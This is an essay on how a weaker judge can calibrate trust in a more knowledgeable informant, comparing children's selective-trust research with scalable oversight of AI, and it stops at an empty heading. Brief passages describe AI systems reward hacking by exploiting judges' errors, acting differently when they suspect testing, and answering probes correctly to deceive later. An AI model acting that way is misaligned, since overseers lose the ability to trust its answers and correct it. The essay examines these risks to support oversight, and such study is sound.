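# How a weaker judge can decide how far to trust a more knowledgeable informant

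## A judge who knows less than the informant

People take much of what they know on the word of others. Hardly anyone has measured the distance to the Moon or watched a virus copy itself. Philosophers call a claim *testimony* when a speaker asks others to believe it on the speaker's word, and they have argued since the seventeenth century about when it is reasonable to accept testimony. Developmental psychologists study how young children decide which testimony to accept. The question also arises in AI safety, because AI systems now give answers that their supervisors could not have worked out and often cannot check.

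A four-year-old sees a squeegee for the first time. One woman tells her it is a toma, another tells her it is a gobi, and she can't look the word up. A software reviewer reads a repair that an AI system wrote for a program he could not have repaired himself. According to the system, the repair closes a security hole and breaks nothing else. The girl and the reviewer both have to decide what to believe when their source knows more than they do.

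The *informant* is the person or AI system that makes a claim, and the *judge* is the one that must decide whether to accept it. The judge cannot observe the informant's reliability directly and must infer it from *cues*, which are observable features such as the informant's past accuracy or tone of confidence. The judge wants *calibrated trust*, which is trust that matches reliability, so that about 80% of the claims judged 80% likely are true. The judge also wants to tell true claims from false ones, which calibration alone does not ensure. A judge who knew only that half of all claims were true could rate every claim 50% likely and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between them.

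Testimony can fail because the informant does not know the truth or does not say what it knows. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) therefore require a reliable informant to have both competence, meaning genuine information, and benevolence, meaning the intention to share that information with this particular audience. This report calls the second condition honesty. An informant can fail it without ill will, simply by being indifferent to the truth. Whether an informant meets either condition depends on the topic and circumstances. In their example, Joan is a good source on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

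### What an assertion is worth

Competence and honesty both affect how much more likely an informant is to assert a claim when it is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for learning from evidence, turns that ratio into a change of belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(informant asserts the claim, if true) / P(informant asserts it, if false)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose the judge gives a claim a probability of 0.3 before the informant speaks, so the prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. An honest informant who gets nine in ten yes-or-no questions right, whichever answer is correct, is nine times as likely to assert the claim when it is true as when it is false. The judge multiplies the prior odds by this likelihood ratio of 9, which gives posterior odds of about 3.86 and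 a probability of about 0.79. A dealer who calls every print an original is equally likely to say it whether or not it is true, so his ratio is 1 and the judge's probability stays at 0.3, however much the dealer knows about prints.

Doubts about an informant's honesty quickly reduce how much a judge can learn from its knowledge. If an informant always knows the answer but has a 50% chance of being the sort who would assert the claim regardless, the probability of hearing the claim is 1 if it is true and 0.5 if it is false. The ratio is then only 2, and the judge ends at about 0.46. For the ratio to return to 9, the judge would have to be about 89% sure that this informant is honest. The ratio can also fall below 1, when an informant asserts mostly falsehoods. A judge who is aware of this should move away from whatever the informant says, and can learn as much from a consistent liar as from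 an honest expert.

The arithmetic is easy once the judge has the two probabilities. A judge who cannot check the claim has to estimate them from cues, and much of the research on children is about which cues they use.

### The conflicting-informants task

In the usual experiment, a child sees two informants who differ in some respect and then chooses between their contradictory claims. Koenig, Clément and Harris used this design in an influential early study, *Trust in Testimony* (2004). *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) reports a later version with three- and four-year-olds.

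In the experiment, a child watches short films in which a man puts an object on a table between two women in different-coloured shirts and asks each of them what it is called. The first four objects are familiar, so the child knows the answers. In one film, one woman calls a brush a brush and the other calls it a plate. After each film, the experimenter repeats both names and asks what the child thinks, which shows whether the child knows the right word. After the fourth film, the experimenter asks which woman was not very good at answering.

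The experimenter then tests the child on four objects the child cannot name, such as a toilet flapper or a sprinkler head. For each object, the experimenter shows a photograph and asks which of the two women the child would like to ask (the *ask* question). Then the film runs, each woman gives a different invented name, and the experimenter asks whether the child thinks the object is, for example, a danu or a modi (the *endorse* question). The ask question comes before either woman has said anything about the object, so it measures whom the child expects to be useful. The endorse question measures whose claim the child accepts after hearing both. The woman in the pink shirt has the better record for half of the children and the woman in yellow for the other half, so a liking for pink cannot produce the result. A child who ignored the records would pick the more accurate woman about half the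 time, and four-year-olds picked her more often than that in every condition.

The task measures how a child ranks two informants. She may pick the better one while trusting both far too much, and her score will not show it. In terms of the formula, the task shows which informant's ratio she treats as larger, but not whether she estimates either ratio accurately. Good performance is therefore evidence of *selective trust*, a tendency to accept claims from some informants and not from others, but only weak evidence of calibrated trust.

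People can also endorse a claim without fully believing it. In *The Quest for Truth* (St. Pierre, White and colleagues, 2025), a single adult falsely told 144 children aged five to seven that the smallest of five Russian dolls was the heaviest. About 86% of the children agreed when the adult had a foreign accent and 87% when she had a local one. The adult then left each child alone with the dolls for a minute. In that time, 72% of the children who had heard the local accent lifted the smallest doll and at least one other, compared with 48% of those who had heard the foreign accent. When the adult came back, only about half of all the children still endorsed her claim. Some may have agreed at first out of politeness, or gone along with the claim until they could check it.

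Selective-learning tasks also seem more reliable for measuring groups than individual children. In *Savvy or haphazard?*, a series of studies with 176 children aged three to six, performance on one task mostly failed to predict performance on another. *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?* cites work in which the order of presentation, or a child's wish to be silly that day, affected individual choices even though the group as a whole favored the accurate informant.

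In the standard task, the child can use the informant's track record. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, removed that record because a judge who meets a new informant in an unfamiliar field has neither a track record to consult nor any independent knowledge of the truth. They showed 225 children aged about four to eleven two animal puppets. One said only tautologies ("a dibleur is a dibleur"), which are certain to be true. The other made informative claims that the children could not check, such as that a dibleur is a bird. Children as young as four preferred to ask and to endorse the informative puppet, though they switched to the tautological one when the informative one made obvious mistakes. Preferring the informative puppet is a sensible way to start, since nobody learns anything from a tautology, but it is also easy to exploit. A detailed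 claim can be false in more ways than a vague one, and a language model can supply any amount of detail whether or not it has the facts.

### Vigilance and credulity

Sperber and colleagues argue that judges should be selective because listeners' and speakers' interests can conflict. A listener benefits when a message is true and relevant, while a speaker benefits when the listener reacts as the speaker wishes, which a false message may achieve just as well. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Since people do keep listening, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners sort messages well enough to benefit on average, using a set of mental mechanisms for *epistemic vigilance* against false or misleading communication.

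Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with a great deal of ordinary trust. People walk through a crowded street without fear of collision partly because everyone pays some attention to everyone else. On this account, a listener interprets an utterance as if she were going to accept it, while other processes look for reasons to doubt the source or the content. She compares the content with the few background beliefs she has already called to mind to understand what the speaker meant. If the two conflict, she has to lower her confidence either in the speaker or in one of her own beliefs. A judge who knows much less than the informant has few beliefs that a false claim could conflict with, so she catches fewer false claims by checking content and depends more on her assessment of the source.

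The opposing view is that people believe by default and doubt only when something prompts them to. Thomas Reid held in 1764 that God had given humans a disposition to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe what others tell them. Mazzarella and Vaccargiu (2024), in *Communication*, trace a secular version through the philosopher Ruth Millikan to Kissine and Klein. Millikan holds that we learn where Johnny is as directly by being told as by seeing him there. Kissine and Klein argue that understanding a sentence brings no built-in safeguard. On this view, people can still filter what they hear, but only under special conditions.

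The best-known evidence for default belief is a 1990 experiment by Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues. Participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When a second task distracted people during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true, but not true statements as false. Gilbert took this to mean that people accept a statement first and need effort to reject it. Sperber and colleagues reply that the falsehood of a statement about a Monishna had no implications for the participants, so they had no reason to make that effort. A later experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues add that a person who doubts only when circumstances call for it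 must notice those circumstances, which already takes some vigilance.

The evidence on whether young children are gullible is mixed, although *To Trust or not to Trust?*, a review of the developmental research, reports that philosophers on both sides used to assume they were. Infants of 16 months notice when someone misuses a familiar word, and two-year-olds often contradict statements they think are false. But three-year-olds did very badly in a game by Couillard and Woodward, which Mascaro and Morin (2014) describe in *Gullible's travel*. A sticker lay under one of two bowls, and a woman always pointed to the empty one. The experimenter had called her tricky, and she would keep the sticker if the child lost. Her pointing always revealed where the sticker was, because it was under the other bowl. The youngest children did not learn this in ten rounds, even though they saw after each one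 where the sticker had been.

Mascaro and Morin reconcile these findings by looking at what each task demands. Three-year-olds can choose sensibly between two informants who disagree, but they have trouble when they must treat what a single informant conveys as false. Weak self-control does not explain this well, because children of the same age reject a confident adult's statement when it contradicts what they can see. Mascaro and Morin suggest that young children can represent falsehood but expect communication to be truthful, and revise that expectation from about the age of four. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) mention another possibility, that a child who keeps following an unreliable adult cares more about getting on with the adult than about being right.

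On this evidence, young children start out trusting what they are told, and they revise that trust much more readily when they can compare two informants. The reviewer has only one AI answer, so he can't make that comparison. As an adult he can be suspicious in ways that a three-year-old cannot, but his situation resembles the one in which young children do worst.

### The same problem with AI systems

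*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people or weaker AI systems supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Ordinary supervision relies on a supervisor who can recognize a good answer, but these methods are supposed to keep working when the supervisor no longer can.

The judge's verdict affects more than a single answer, because developers train AI systems on approval. Commonly, people (or another AI system in their place) compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training adjusts the main system towards answers that the predictor scores highly. Training therefore favours whatever the judge approves of, which matches the truth only as far as the judge can recognise it. An AI system may then learn to earn approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better, which researchers call *reward hacking*.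 If a false answer looks as good to the judge as a true one, approval doesn't favour the true one, and the ratio in the formula can drift towards 1.

In *consultancy*, one expert argues for one answer to a judge, who may ask questions. If the experimenter assigns that answer by tossing a coin, the fact that the expert defends it has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the judge can learn only from the expert's arguments and replies to his questions.

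In *debate*, two experts argue for opposing answers, or one criticises the other's answer, before the judge decides. An opponent who knows the subject can point out a flaw that the judge would have missed, leaving the judge a narrower dispute to settle than the original question. The hope is that false answers are harder to defend against such an opponent than true ones. That may not hold if the judge finds a misleading objection as persuasive as a sound one.

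### Where the comparison with children may fail

Most adults mean children well. Sperber and colleagues give teaching one's own children as an example of a situation where a speaker gains nothing by misleading. A strong bias to believe is therefore a good policy for a child among parents and teachers. The psychologist Vikram Jaswal, quoted in Live Science's *The Best Way to Lie to a 3-Year-Old*, describes it as a shortcut that saves children from having to evaluate what people say. An overseer has no comparable reason to assume that an AI system is honest. Researchers who study children have also concentrated on whether informants are competent and paid little attention to their motives, as Köymen and Dutilh Novaes observe in *Reasoning and Trust*.

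An AI system can be trained on its overseer's approval, so the overseer's mistakes can shape it over many thousands of rounds. Children don't train adults this way. A parent may bend the truth to please a four-year-old, but the parent's knowledge and habits of speech come from elsewhere. A cue that works well for children, such as confidence or a wealth of detail, may therefore stop working for an overseer because he has been rewarding it.

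Children also become better judges as they grow up. In *When children can explain why they believe a claim*, scepticism about a surprising claim rose by about 0.12 per year of age on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Development of strategic social information seeking*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2021) gave 218 children aged three to eight a locked box and a choice of four people to watch, only some of whom could show them what they needed to know. Older children chose better, and the seven- and eight-year-olds did particularly well. A child who accepts the wrong name for a squeegee will probably hear the right one before long. The reviewer can learn too, but the AI systems he reviews are also improving, and if they improve faster than he does, he may never be able to check what he approved earlier.

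## Testing the informant on questions the judge can answer

A judge who cannot check an informant's claim can ask the informant questions whose answers the judge already knows, count how many the informant gets right, and assume that the informant is about as reliable on the questions the judge cannot answer. The girl with the squeegee knows what a brush is, so she can notice which woman calls it a plate. The software reviewer can give the AI system thirty bugs that he has already repaired and compare its repairs with his own.

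To use the test results, the judge must infer an error rate from a limited number of answers, then apply that rate to questions of a different kind. Statistical methods can quantify the risk in the first step. The second step depends on how similar the two kinds of question are, which the test score doesn't measure.

### What children do with a track record

In *Trust in Testimony*, some of the three- and four-year-olds could say on both of two tasks which informant was always right and which was always wrong. Those children went on to prefer the reliable informant's names for new objects. The others, who couldn't consistently remember which informant was which, chose indiscriminately.

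Real informants are usually right about some things and wrong about others, so Pasquini and colleagues varied how many of four familiar objects each informant named correctly. They tested 41 children in one experiment and 57 in another. The table shows how often the children then sided with the more accurate informant on new names, where chance is 50%.

| Correct names out of four (better / worse informant) | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
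|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | 67% | 88% |
| 4 / 1 | 68% | 80% |
| 3 / 0, first experiment | 50% | 80% |
| 3 / 0, second experiment | 55% | 69% |
| 3 / 1 | 51% | 62% |

Three-year-olds preferred the better informant only if she had made no mistakes. They showed no clear preference for a woman who got three out of four names right over a woman who got every name wrong. When the experimenter asked which of the two was not very good at answering, some children objected that this was true of both. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds trust an informant until her first error and mistrust her afterwards. This rule makes some sense for questions this easy, since an adult who calls a ball a cookie is behaving very oddly. But it gives the child no way to choose between two informants who have both made mistakes.

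The four-year-olds in the first experiment might have been comparing error rates, or they might have been following two simple rules, trusting anyone who is always right and distrusting anyone who is always wrong. The second experiment therefore included a pairing where neither rule applies, with one informant getting three right and the other getting one right. Four-year-olds still accepted the better informant's names more often than chance, but only 62% of the time, and they showed no preference when choosing whom to ask. The evidence that four-year-olds track error rates is therefore a fairly weak preference in one condition.

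Four-year-olds may also be counting errors instead of tracking the error rate. Every informant answered four questions, so the two methods gave the same ranking. Pasquini and colleagues suggest comparing an informant who gets four of eight questions right with one who gets none of four. Both make four errors, so only a child who tracks the error rate should prefer the first. A judge who only counts errors penalises whichever informant has answered more questions.

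Children seem able to prefer an accurate informant without understanding why another informant errs. Eighteen children in the first experiment failed every question about false beliefs, such as what a friend would expect to find in a crayon box that really holds candles. Even so, they favoured an informant with a perfect record. It is also unclear whether children take a wrong name for a joke, a lie or an honest mistake. In a follow-up that Pasquini and colleagues describe, children still preferred the accurate informant a week later, which makes it less likely that they had taken the errors for jokes.

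*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children’s selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) pooled 51 studies containing 88 experiments with children aged three to six. One meta-analysis found a medium-to-large preference for the more knowledgeable informant, which was stronger at four than at three. Another found a preference of similar size for informants with positive social characteristics. A third covered experiments in which the more knowledgeable informant had the less appealing social characteristics. Four- to six-year-olds consistently sided with her, but three-year-olds did not.

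If social considerations weaken the effect of an informant's record on trust, a machine's record might count for more than a person's. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, on average just over four years old, to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or human. The children trusted the voice assistants and robots that had been accurate and distrusted those that had not. They generally trusted the humans, including the inaccurate ones. One reason may be that a child has more to lose by contradicting a person than by contradicting a machine. Children's beliefs about whether an informant could act and think for itself also explained some of the variation in their trust of voice assistants and humans, so children might be somewhat more willing to trust an inaccurate machine if it seemed more like a person.

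An informant's record can also guide how much checking to do. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) had 60 young children judge ten statements about animals. Half of the children heard only true statements, and the other half heard some false ones. All the children then heard that every zorpie, a kind of alien, has exactly three eyes under its glasses. They could look under the glasses of up to 20 zorpies, one at a time, before deciding whether to believe the claim. Children who had heard some false statements checked 6.63 zorpies on average, compared with 2.17 for those who had heard only true ones. A few children checked all 20, but the difference remained when the researchers capped the count at eight.

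In a second experiment, 62 children heard each statement as a separate search result in a different voice, and between 0% and 80% of the statements were false. The more false statements children had heard, the more they checked, and this was clearest among the older children. They seem to have been judging the source as a whole rather than any one speaker.

The zorpies did all have three eyes, so the extra checking gained these children nothing. Orticio and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much it would have helped if the claim had been false. One case is easy to calculate. If two of the 20 zorpies were exceptions, a child who checked two at random would find an exception about 19% of the time, and a child who checked seven would find one about 59% of the time. Checking an expert is rarely as quick and conclusive as looking under the zorpies' glasses. Even so, the result is a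 warning for anyone who supervises a good AI system, because as the system's visible errors become rarer, the supervisor gets less of the experience that made these children check.

### How far a record reaches

If a woman names brushes correctly, that is a reason to believe her about squeegees, but a much weaker reason to ask her to lift a heavy box. In *Children’s selective trust decisions*, Hermes, Behne and colleagues (2018) tested whether 75 four- and five-year-olds make this distinction. The children watched videos of pairs of puppets. In one pair, one puppet lifted heavy things such as a sack of potatoes and the other failed to lift even a cup. In another, one puppet gave expert names for objects and the other gave wrong names. The experimenters then asked the children which puppet would know the name of an unfamiliar object and which would be good at a task that needed strength.

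Children chose the more competent puppet even for unrelated skills. They expected the strong puppet to know more names than the weak one, and the puppet that knew names to be better at lifting. Psychologists call this a *halo effect*, in which a good impression in one respect spreads to others. The preference was somewhat stronger when the skill was relevant, so the children gave relevance some weight. The effect remained when children could answer "both."

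The same children then chose between the strong puppet and the knowledgeable one. This time they mostly picked the strong puppet for lifting and the knowledgeable one for names. The 46 children who could correctly say at the end which puppet was strong and which was smart had almost ten times the odds of choosing the relevant expert, and the other 29 chose at chance.

Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), in *The Development of Selective Trust*, explain such results with a dual-process account. Fast, automatic processes produce a default answer using one of two rules of thumb: to trust what people say and, if there are two informants, to trust the better one. Slower reasoning about who is good at what can override the default, but it takes effort and some knowledge of the skills involved. This reasoning tends to occur when the rules of thumb give no answer, as when both puppets are impressive.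 The account also fits the earlier finding that young children do worst with a single informant who misleads them, because nothing then competes with the rule of trusting people.

An account with two processes can explain success by one and failure by the other, so it needs independent signs of which one was at work. Hermes and colleagues predict that people will find fast judgements harder to justify, and that distracted or hurried adults will fall back on them. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* (Schütte, Mani and Behne, 2020) reports an experiment that bears on the first prediction. It reversed the usual order for 42 five-year-olds. Two women first disagreed about which of two objects was a "Mido", and the children saw only later that one of the women misnamed familiar things. Of the 42 children, 29 (69%) then chose the object that the reliable woman had pointed to, and 16 of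 those 29 explained the choice by her reliability. They could not simply have paid more attention to her when they learned the word, because they did not yet know she was reliable. An adult judge who discovers an error can also go back and reassess what the informant said before.

A bad reputation seems to spread across subjects more than a good one. Hermes and colleagues cite work by Koenig and Jaswal in which children avoided an incompetent informant even outside the subject she had got wrong, but did not favour an expert over a neutral person outside the expert's field. Much of the halo effect in the puppet experiment may therefore come from children avoiding the weak and ignorant puppets. A person comparing two AI systems, one of them plainly worse, faces the kind of choice in which children stopped considering which skill the task needed.

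Language models acting as judges also have to decide how far an informant's record on some questions justifies trusting the informant on others. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models, several of them more than a year old, the records of two forecasters in an invented village. Over twenty weeks, one had predicted the river level correctly 18 times and the other 10 times. Guan measured how many more points out of 100 a model gave a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it.

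For new river forecasts, the advantage ranged from 15.5 to 41.1 points. Five of the models also applied the record to claims about hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens caused a recurring fever, with advantages of 18.2 to 30.3 points. They hardly applied it to claims about spiritual causes, such as spirits of the burial ground. The sixth model, Llama-3.3-70B, barely used the record for anything except more forecasts.

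A small advantage on spiritual claims could mean that the models found those claims too improbable for any endorsement to help. Guan tested this by having the models answer as residents of a village where people believe in spirits, which raised the starting probabilities well above the bottom of the scale. The gap between natural and spiritual claims remained in four of the five models and closed in the fifth.

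Guan reads the results as evidence that most of these models judge whether a record is relevant, but their standard for relevance was fairly loose. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave the better forecaster about as much extra credit on natural causes as on the river. Even when he explained that he read a marked post in the water, which gave him no information about goats, five models still gave him an advantage of 11.5 to 26 points on natural causes. When he attributed his forecasts to a river spirit instead, every model trusted him less about natural causes, although his record was the same. The task never revealed what had caused the fever, so none of these answers counts as an error. But the models' readiness to consult a river forecaster about goats looks much like the children's readiness to consult a weightlifter about names.

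### How many questions are enough

*Savvy or haphazard?* shows how little a four-question test can measure. Each child took three such tests. In one, the better informant was the more accurate one; in another, the more confident one; and in the third, the one who had looked inside a box. Seventy-two of the children retook all three tests with new materials, usually within about two weeks. Their scores barely correlated with their earlier scores on the same test: 0.18 for accuracy, 0.19 for confidence and −0.12 for looking in the box. The lack of correlation between the three tests, mentioned earlier, therefore may not mean that children have three separate skills.

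Noise limits how strongly two measurements can correlate. The expected observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.18 and 0.19, even identical skills would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.18. The lack of correlation is therefore weak evidence that the skills are separate.

A judge who asks an informant four questions has the same trouble. Suppose the informant's true error rate is *p* and the judge draws questions at random. The probability of *n* correct answers in a row is

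(1 − p)ⁿ

After a perfect score, the judge can set an upper limit on the informant's error rate by finding the rate *p* at which such a score would happen only 5% of the time. For 30 questions, (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.095, so the judge can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 10%. With only four questions, the limit is 53%. As a rule of thumb, the limit after *n* correct answers and no errors is about 3/*n*, so the judge needs roughly 300 correct answers to get below 1% and 3,000 to get below 0.1%. One error in the 30 raises the limit from 9.5% to about 15%.

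If an informant gets 9.5% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and errors are equally likely in both directions, the likelihood ratio is about 9.5. Thirty perfect answers therefore support roughly the same ratio as the earlier example of an honest informant who is right nine times in ten, which was 9. That may be enough for a decision about a squeegee, but a reviewer who approves a thousand repairs with an error rate just under the 9.5% limit could let through almost a hundred faulty ones.

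The calculation also assumes that the judge picked the informant before seeing the score. Suppose a company tests twenty AI systems, each with a true error rate of 10%, and keeps one with a perfect score. Each system has about a 4% chance of getting 30 questions right, but the chance that at least one of the twenty gets them all right is about 58%. The chosen system's perfect score is therefore very weak evidence of its accuracy, and the company should test it again on new questions. Thirty versions of one question also provide less evidence than thirty different questions, because an informant who can answer one version can probably answer them all.

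Above all, the limit applies only to questions like the probes, and only if the informant treats the probes like any other questions. AI systems sometimes suspect that they are being tested and may then behave differently, and an informant that intends to deceive later has good reason to answer the probes correctly.

### From easy questions to hard ones

People's rough sense of which questions are harder works well for judging other people. Someone who can do calculus can usually add, and someone who answers every moderately difficult question correctly will probably manage slightly harder ones. An AI system's abilities don't have to follow the human order of difficulty, so its success on questions that look easy can mislead a judge about how it will do on questions that look hard, and vice versa.

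Suppose an AI system errs on 2% of a reviewer's easy questions and on 40% of his hard ones. It has about a 55% chance of answering 30 easy questions without an error. If it does, the reviewer would take its error rate to be below 10%, even though it is 40% on the hard questions, which are the ones he needs help with. Asking 300 easy questions would only give him a more precise estimate of the error rate on easy questions.

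Random sampling cannot fully solve this. The judge can only draw probes from questions it can already answer, so even a careful sample will include none of the questions it wants help with.

A judge can narrow the knowledge gap between itself and the informant by finding questions on which the judge has a temporary advantage. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists, with answers that are easy to verify but hard to guess. Many contributors adapted a problem from one of their own recent papers. One problem takes a quantity calculated in a paper for a five-dimensional spacetime and asks for it in four dimensions. A physicist who worked on that paper needed about a day to adapt the calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that the few other experts able to do it would, without AI, have needed several days to reconstruct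 and extend the original work. Because contributors know the answers from earlier work, they can ask questions much harder than any they could solve on the spot.

The best system, GPT-6 Astra, answered 98% of these problems correctly at an average cost of under $3 each. If the problems were a random sample, one error in 50 would put its error rate below about 9% by the calculation above. The sample was not quite random, because the organisers recruited partly from people they knew and some fields offer more checkable calculations than others.

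Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a verifiable answer comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, decided which question to answer with it and turned that question into something to calculate. Nearly perfect scores on the calculations are strong evidence that a physicist can delegate calculations to the system, but much weaker evidence about how well it judges which theory to pursue. Another physicist would find its claims about which theory to pursue the hardest to check.

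### When the answer key is wrong

Testing an informant on known answers assumes that the judge knows them. A more knowledgeable informant can look wrong to a judge who knows less. A child, for example, checks the names an informant gives things against her own vocabulary. In the puppet experiment, the expert puppet called a jacket a "ski jacket", and the experimenters made sure that every expert name included the ordinary one so that children would not mistake it for an error.

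How often the informant is right when the key marks it wrong depends on how good the informant is. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, and the informant's errors are independent of the key's and never match them. An informant that errs on 20% of questions will disagree with the key on 24% of them, and in about one in six of those disagreements the informant will be right and the key wrong. An informant that errs on only 1% will disagree with the key on about 6% of questions, and will be right in about five out of six of those disagreements. The better the informant, the more likely it is that a wrong mark reflects an error in the key. A judge who followed the three-year-olds' rule and gave up on anyone after one apparent error would end up rejecting even the best informants.

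An informant's answer can be marked wrong because of a fault in the test or its grading. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty members and graduate researchers audit six widely used physics tests for AI systems in their own subfields. On the three tests that drew on existing exercises, the auditors attributed 148 of 152 supposed errors to a faulty question, a wrong reference answer or a grading mistake, and only four to the AI model. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key gave √6P/18, which is equal.

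After the auditors repaired 29 of the 50 questions on a test of condensed matter theory and dropped one, the average score of the model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Corrections to the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, raised its score there from 47.3% to 78.7%.

The second rise probably overstates the improvement. On that test and three others, the auditors examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong on in every attempt in a separate run. They removed the faulty ones they found, so the new score covers fewer of the questions the model had done badly on. They did not look for wrong answers that the grader had marked right. The condensed matter result is better evidence because the auditors kept nearly every question, although clarifying a question may also make it easier. Ansari and colleagues maintain that the repairs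 did not simplify the physics.

Even questions written by leading specialists can be ambiguous. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues discovered that two of their questions didn't specify a convention, and their answer key allows for the choices the systems had made. They also report that some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions. That can make a key more accurate but also less independent. If the key and the informant's answer contain the same mistake, the informant is marked correct.

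A judge who investigates only the questions where the informant disagrees with the answer key will keep finding reasons to raise a good informant's score and none to lower it. The judge also needs to recheck some of the agreements, preferably with help from someone who has seen neither the key nor the informant's answer.

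## Reading the informant's confidence

A judge can learn from a track record how often an informant errs, but not which answers are wrong. The informant may have some idea which ones are. If a witness says she is certain of one claim and only guessing at another, the judge can trust the first more, provided the witness is right more often when she sounds sure. Some people sound sure whether or not they know the answer, so their confidence doesn't help the judge.

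### Confidence and calibration

An informant's *confidence* is how sure she says she is, or seems to be, of an answer. Like trust, it is calibrated if it matches how often she is right.

Ann and Bea each answer 100 multiple-choice questions, and each gets 60 right. Ann says she is 90% sure of every answer. Bea says she is 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% sure of the other 50, of which 15 are right. A judge who looked only at accuracy would rate them equally.

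The *Brier score* separates them. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that each answer is right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better.

Ann: 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33

Bea, when she says 90%: 0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09

Bea, when she says 30%: 0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.21

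Bea gives each kind of answer half the time, so her score is 0.15.

An informant who got 60 right and said 60% every time would score 0.24. Like the earlier judge who rated every claim 50% likely, she would be calibrated but unhelpful. Ann scores 0.09 worse because she is overconfident, and Bea scores 0.09 better because she separates her good answers from her doubtful ones. A judge who knows Ann's record can read her "90%" as 60%, which brings her score down to 0.24. This correction can't bring it down to Bea's 0.15, because Ann says the same thing about her right and wrong answers.

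The difference matters most when the judge can check only some of the answers. A judge with time to check 50 of Bea's answers would choose the ones she rated at 30% and find 35 of her 40 errors. Checking 50 of Ann's would find about 20 errors, because the judge could only pick answers at random.

### Children and confident speakers

Birch, Akmal and Frampton reported in 2010 that two-year-olds would rather learn from an adult who looks sure than from one who shrugs and looks puzzled, even when neither says how certain she is.

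Preschoolers seem to take confidence as a sign of what the speaker knows at that moment. Juteau, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Do children interpret informants' confidence as person-specific or situational?*, showed 51 four- and five-year-olds one woman who named familiar objects confidently and another who named them hesitantly. For some children, the women swapped manners before naming unfamiliar objects. These children sided with whichever woman was now confident on an average of 3.55 of five trials, compared with 3.75 for children who saw no swap. Going by current confidence is reasonable if speakers are calibrated, but a child who ignores earlier confidence won't notice that someone sounds sure about everything.

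Older children also follow the more confident speaker. In *Children Use the Relative Confidence of People With Conflicting Perspectives* (Baer, Engelmann and Kidd, 2025), 92 children aged five to ten helped a detective find out which of four monsters had broken the rules. The monsters differed in one feature, such as number of spots, and two witnesses named different monsters. When one witness was confident and the other was not, children chose the monster named by the confident witness on 54% of trials at ages five to seven and 60% at ages eight to ten, compared with 25% expected by chance.

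Age made more difference when the witnesses were equally sure or equally unsure. In those cases, the older group chose the monster between the two suspects 48% of the time, against 23% for the younger group. Using a fitted model, Baer and colleagues estimated that the change happens at about 8.4 years. By that age, many children treat equal confidence as a reason to give two reports equal weight. The children in the study had no information about whether either witness's confidence was justified.

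As children get older, they start to trust an informant's past accuracy over her confidence. In Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, 96 four- and five-year-olds heard a confident and a hesitant woman disagree about unfamiliar animals. Children who knew nothing else about the women sided with the confident one 59% of the time. Others had first heard the confident woman make four mistakes like saying that whales live in the ground, while the hesitant woman got everything right. These children sided with the confident woman only 41% of the time. The younger half of this group was at chance (49%), while the older half sided with her 32% of the time.

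In *An Investigation of the Epistemic and Social Credibility Cues*, Fobert (2024) asked what children infer from confidence. In one study, 84 children aged three to eight heard a confident woman and a hesitant woman name pictures that the children could not see. The children then guessed which woman had written various labels. Six- to eight-year-olds credited the confident woman with 66% of the correct labels and 40% of the incorrect ones. Younger children showed no reliable pattern.

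In a companion study, 87 children could see the pictures, and the confident woman misnamed four out of five while the hesitant woman made no mistakes. The older children now attributed only 23% of the correct labels to the confident woman, and 86% of the incorrect ones. The younger children also attributed most of the incorrect labels to her, but only 61%, and they were at chance on the correct ones. School-age children apparently assume that a confident person is accurate until they see otherwise.

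Children have more trouble judging an informant's confidence when nobody could know the answer. Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil gave children aged five to ten questions such as how many leaves there are on all the trees in the world. One informant gave an exact number in the hundreds of trillions, and the other said that it was impossible to answer precisely. Five- and six-year-olds thought the informant who gave a number was the better expert, and only children over nine preferred the one who admitted ignorance. Even the youngest could tell that such facts are harder to find out than, say, the number of windows in the White House, but they did not apply this knowledge to the person who claimed to have the answer.

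### Confident mistakes and honest guesses

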